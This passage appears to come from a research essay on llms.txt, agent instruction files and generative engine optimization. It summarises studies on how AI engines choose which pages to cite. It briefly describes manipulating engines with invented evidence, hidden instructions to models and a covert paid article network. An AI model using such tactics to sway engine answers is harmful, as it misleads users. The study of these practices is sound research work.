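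John Mueller of Google argues that a site owner's description of their own site does little to help Google Search, which already has an index of individual pages and has to choose among competing sites (Southern, 2026, *Google's Mueller Says llms.txt Can't Help LLMs Differentiate Sites*). He does see a narrow role for llms.txt once an agent has arrived at a site, which is the situation the Lighthouse check covers. A site owner can therefore reasonably publish the file for agents without expecting it to bring more citations in search.

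Linehan quotes Mueller calling the file a "temporary crutch" that may save coding tools some tokens. Howard's complaint about messy HTML may matter less as models improve, but his other reason should last longer, because even a capable agent can save time if someone who knows the site has picked out the important pages.

For site owners who want crawlers to collect their pages for training, Mueller suggests a sitemap with the default name or an RSS feed, which is a machine-readable list of a site's latest posts (Southern, 2026, *Google's Mueller Says AI Crawlers Access Sitemaps & RSS In His Logs*).

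### Instructions addressed to agents

Howard describes agents using llms.txt on demand while they assist a user, which is close to the intermediary view. Discourse, a forum software company, also assumes that agents are assisting a user. In the default file it describes in *Automatically generated llms.txt*, Discourse tells agents not to impersonate people and to post only when a human explicitly asks for that post.

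This goes beyond what Howard designed the file to do. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) says that llms.txt helps agents read a site efficiently but doesn't help them interact with it responsibly. Agents may follow Discourse's instructions, but the format doesn't force them to.

Programmers already have a more established way to instruct agents, which is to put a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project's code repository, the shared folder that holds its code and history. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and AGENTS.md is an open format for coding agents. Someone has to write down the project's conventions because an agent often starts without the experience human contributors get from having colleagues review their work.

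*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) looked for these files in 22,854 popular GitHub repositories active in the previous 90 days. Of these, 26.3% had at least one, compared with 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median set of instructions was 818 words. Nearly all contained rules, and about half told the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Three quarters of the instructions gave no reason.

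These files are much closer to being written for machines than the average llms.txt is. An llms.txt file mostly points agents to documentation that people also read, whereas only 8.3% of the projects in Zarzycki's census addressed human contributors anywhere in their instructions. People also seem to maintain these files better. About a third showed signs of being created with a template, shared text or AI help, but projects had since edited 82% of them.

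It is still unclear how much the instructions help. Zarzycki cites controlled studies with mixed results for agents' success and costs, including one in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. A project's maintainers can test this by giving an agent the same job with and without the file.

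## Generative engine optimization: what gets a page cited

An llms.txt file helps an agent that has already reached a website. Generative engine optimization (GEO) tries to influence an earlier step, when a generative engine, such as ChatGPT with search, chooses which pages to use. Agencies that sell GEO often tell publishers to add FAQ sections, summary boxes and structured data, which is code that labels a page's contents for machines. Whether these additions work depends on how the engine gets from a question to a citation.

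### From question to citation

Generative engines don't always search before answering, and when they don't, they have no pages to cite. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, mentions tests in which ChatGPT gave 57.8% of its answers without searching.

If the engine does search, a model turns the question into several searches. Google calls this query fan-out. When someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for example, the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The engine ranks the pages it finds, reads some of them and writes an answer that cites a few.

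*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) follows these steps in ChatGPT through OpenAI's API (the interface other programs use to access its models), which returns the searches and the ranked list of pages. ChatGPT turned each question into about four searches and kept 43% of the user's words. It added a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28% of the searches. On average it consulted 26 pages and cited three.

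A page has to get through every step, so its overall chance of a citation is a product:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Each kind of optimization acts on a different part of the process.

| Step | What might influence it |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | Very little that a publisher controls |
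| Rewriting the question | How well the model knows a brand from training |
| Retrieving and ranking pages | Pages that crawlers can read, links from other sites, titles and paragraphs that address the question, articles placed on other sites |
| Writing the answer and citing | Quotations, statistics and clearer wording on a page the model already has |

### The founding experiment

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues named generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023), which they presented at a conference in 2024. They collected 10,000 queries and set aside 1,000 for testing. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it, and compared the answers from before and after the edit. The experiment therefore tested only the last step in the table.

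"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine kinds of edit. Three added quotations, statistics or references to sources. The other six made the text more fluent, simpler or more authoritative, or added technical terms, unusual words or keywords from the query.

Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, estimates how much of an answer comes from a page and gives more weight to text near the top:

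$$\mathrm{Imp}(c, r) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s| \, e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S_r} |s|}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of sentences in answer $r$ that cite page $c$, and $S_r$ is the set of all sentences in the answer. A sentence $s$ has $|s|$ words and position $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ in the answer, and $|S|$ is the number of sentences. If a sentence cited several pages, the researchers divided its word count equally among them. They then scaled the scores so that those for all the pages in an answer add up to 100%.

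Suppose an answer has three 20-word sentences, citing pages A, B and C respectively. The owner of page C then adds a good quotation, and the model writes 40 words about that page instead of 20.

| Page | Weight of its sentence | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cited first | 0.72 | 44.8% | 36.5% |
| B, cited second | 0.51 | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| C, cited third | 0.37 | 23.0% | 37.4% |

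Page A loses almost a fifth of its share, although the model wrote exactly the same sentence about it as before.

In the real experiment, an unedited page had an average share of 19.3%, close to the 20% expected with five pages. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, improving fluency to 24.7% and adding references to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a 41% increase and the main basis for the claim that GEO can improve visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez complains that people often repeat the figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The increase means that a page the model had already received took up about eight more percentage points of the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone visited the page. They also tested Perplexity, where quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%, but they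 uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

Because the shares always add up to 100%, one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the page ranked first lost 30.3%. This may help small websites compete with large ones, as they suggest, but the average page gains nothing when every page makes the same edit.

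The additions also didn't have to be true. In one example, a page credited a figure on Swiss chocolate consumption to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and its visibility rose by 132.4%. Martinez lists the lack of a strict check on such additions as one of the experiment's limitations.

### Later tests of the edits

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that most methods of this kind were largely ineffective. According to Martinez, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant improvement, and none of the three involved answering questions. Moving a page higher in the list of sources the model received worked better than most rewriting. Gains shrank as the same method was applied to more pages.

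Martinez argues that these findings don't contradict the original ones, because Puerto and colleagues measured a different outcome and let several pages compete. That explains some of the difference. But *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), which appeared after the survey, retested the three strongest edits from 2023 on ten current families of engines and found that they didn't change citation on any of them. This retest also supplied the engines with their sources, so a difference in retrieval can't explain the result. The most likely explanation is that current models process text differently from GPT-3.5.

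An edit can reduce citations if it makes a page harder to find. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents that included retrieval and ranking. Optimizing only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to be among the top 20 results and reduced citations by 6%. In a hypothetical case, if an engine retrieves a page half the time and cites it in 20% of those cases, the page has a 10% chance of being cited. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 24% but lowers the retrieval rate to 40%, that chance falls to 9.6%. An experiment that always supplies the page to the engine would show only the improvement from 20% to 24%.

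### Comparing pages on the same website

Chen and Koudas studied the whole process by collecting 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days in the summer of 2026. Most of the questions were about home internet in the United States, and the rest were about business software. Engines cite popular websites more often for many reasons, so they compared each page with others on the same site. The table shows the difference in citations associated with each feature in the home internet data.

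| Feature | Comparing all websites | Comparing pages on the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| FAQ section | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Author information | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Faster loading (per standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. FAQ sections appear on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter, so anyone who compares pages across websites will mistake the effect of a site's popularity for an effect of the FAQ. An agency that copies the layout of frequently cited pages will make the same mistake.

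Addressing the questions people asked did make a difference. A page had 15.5% more citations if its best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better, and 14.1% more if its title did.

Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. Chen and Koudas then sent the questions through the API 13 more times to see what ChatGPT's search returned. How often a page appeared in the results, and how high, explained 32% of the variation. Every page that ChatGPT cited was in its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

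The comparison between 32% and 2.8% makes content look less important than it is. Retrieval comes just before citation, so it should predict citation well, and a page's content affects whether the engine retrieves it. The figures show where engines reject most pages, but not what a publisher should change. Chen and Koudas found that how well a page's text matched ChatGPT's searches explained little of the order in which ChatGPT ranked pages.

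The researchers used small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar) through APIs, which may not behave like the apps most people use. The questions were all commercial and came from organisations that use the researchers' monitoring platform. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers about home internet. The comparison within websites is observational, so pages with good titles may have had other advantages.

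A second study, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026), reached similar conclusions about page features after examining about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Moore and Dunne work for a company that sells GEO services, yet they found that the usual checklist made little or no difference when they compared pages on the same site. The best predictor among page features was again how well the text matched the questions.

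But the two studies disagree about how much the website matters. Moore and Dunne found that only about 14% of the variation in citations was between pages of the same site, while Chen and Koudas put this at 87%. If Moore and Dunne are right, a little-known site can gain only a limited amount by improving its pages. Their use of sites from software companies and their competitors doesn't explain the disagreement, because Chen and Koudas found even smaller differences between websites in their own data on business software.

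### Different engines, different pages

*Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) put 15 questions about AI visibility software to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. When two engines answered the same question on the same day, they cited no page in common 84.9% of the time. *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite* (Bajemon and Rochet, 2026) gave ten engines the same five sources, and the engines largely agreed on which to cite, with an average rank correlation of 0.704. Tannenbaum's sample is tiny and the two studies used different questions, but together they suggest that engines cite different pages mainly because they find different pages.

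An engine's citations also vary between runs of the same question. In Chen and Koudas's tests, the pages ChatGPT cited on two runs on the same day overlapped by only 15%, so a publisher learns very little from checking once whether a chatbot cites their site.

A business can also appear in an answer when no cited page names it. This happened in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that wasn't in the question, presumably because it had learned the name in training. Chen and Koudas also asked the model for recommendations without letting it search. ChatGPT later included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases if it had recommended the brand without searching, and in 11% if it hadn't. So influencing models through training, as Gwern wants to do with his values, can also help a company get its pages retrieved.

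However, being well known doesn't always help a brand. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model descriptions of competing products, with and without the brand names. Revealing the names made the cable company Spectrum 33 percentage points less likely to reach the top three and Google Fiber 12 points more likely. The models had little information about the small software vendors in the other dataset, and for them it mattered much more whether a cited page on someone else's website mentioned them.

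### Google's advice to publishers

In a guide published on 15 May, Google (2026) says that ordinary search engine optimization still works because the AI features in Search use its existing ranking systems. It tells publishers to ignore llms.txt, special structured data, breaking pages into small chunks, and rewriting text for AI. It also advises against seeking inauthentic mentions on other sites. Google tells publishers to "Write content for your human audience" and to offer something that other pages don't, such as a first-hand review. Its spam rules prohibit creating a separate page for every search a model might make if the main purpose is to manipulate the results.

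Research supports Google's advice on structured data, though Google has an interest in discouraging people from gaming its search engine. There is less support for the assumption that pages ranking high in ordinary search will also be cited in AI answers. Martinez cites an audit in which 53% of the domains in AI Overviews weren't among the top ten ordinary results. Fan-out may explain some of this, since a page can rank well for a search that the user never sees. ChatGPT's sources overlap even less with Google's results. In Chen and Koudas's tests, 97% of the pages it retrieved weren't in Google's top 50 for the same searches.

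Google also says that writers don't need to include every wording of a question, because its systems recognize synonyms. This fits Chen and Koudas's finding that ChatGPT's ranking depended more on similar meaning than on shared words. The evidence supports giving a page an accurate title and answering the question plainly, which probably helps human readers too.

### Optimized pages and paid placements

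Many pages probably go further than this. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on pages before and after GEO edits, then applied it to 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.90% of them. Among pages with a last-modified date, the share flagged rose from 7.02% for 2024 to 16.36% for 2026. The detector flagged 11 of the 54 Amazon pages and none of the 613 from English Wikipedia. On flagged pages, 69% of citations led to sources that were hard to verify, usually because they had no accountable editor.

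These are rough estimates, because nobody knows which pages had been optimized. In tests, the detector's false alarm rate differed by about 11 percentage points between AI-written and human-written pages. Some of the increase since 2024 may therefore reflect the spread of AI writing.

Martinez would call it manipulation when someone invents evidence, hides instructions to the model in a page or conceals a commercial motive. To study a business that conceals its motive, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, paid a Chinese GEO vendor to publish two articles promoting a fictitious company. From the accounts that posted the articles, they traced a network of 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They estimated that the 1,985 accounts they analysed had published 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary consumer goods and services. Between 2024 and 2025, as Chinese assistants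 began to search the web, articles that rank or recommend products grew from 16% to 57% of the placements on the main platform, Bilibili.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants the kinds of question these articles were written to answer. Accounts in the network wrote 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Including every page that named a client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a larger set of questions, eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories.

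It is unclear how much the network contributed to this. Some clients also had independent coverage, and clients with more placements weren't named more often. The articles also didn't always keep bad news out of the answers. Of 25 answers about a client that sells stock advice, 19 mentioned that a regulator had penalised it.

### Written for machines, paid for by people

The network's accounts on Bilibili have a median of nine followers. Tang and colleagues write that generative engines give promoters "a path that needs no reader at all", meaning no human reader of the article itself. Its title and layout only have to get an engine to select it. In Goedecke's view, the engine is still just an intermediary. The clients would surely agree, since they are paying to reach customers, but the writers they pay have to write for the engine first.

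Evidence that GEO brings in customers is much weaker than evidence about citations. Martinez found very few studies that measured visits or sales. One followed a website that had optimized some of its pages. Total visits from ChatGPT increased 5.7 times, but visits to the untouched pages had already increased 3.5 times as ChatGPT grew. The researchers estimated that optimization had multiplied visits by about 1.8, though one of their checks showed that the result could have been due to chance.

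The network has 448 articles with nearly the same title, all about which brand of liver-support tablets is best. An article like this reaches its first audience when an AI assistant retrieves it, even if no person opens the page, but the client earns nothing until somebody buys the tablets.
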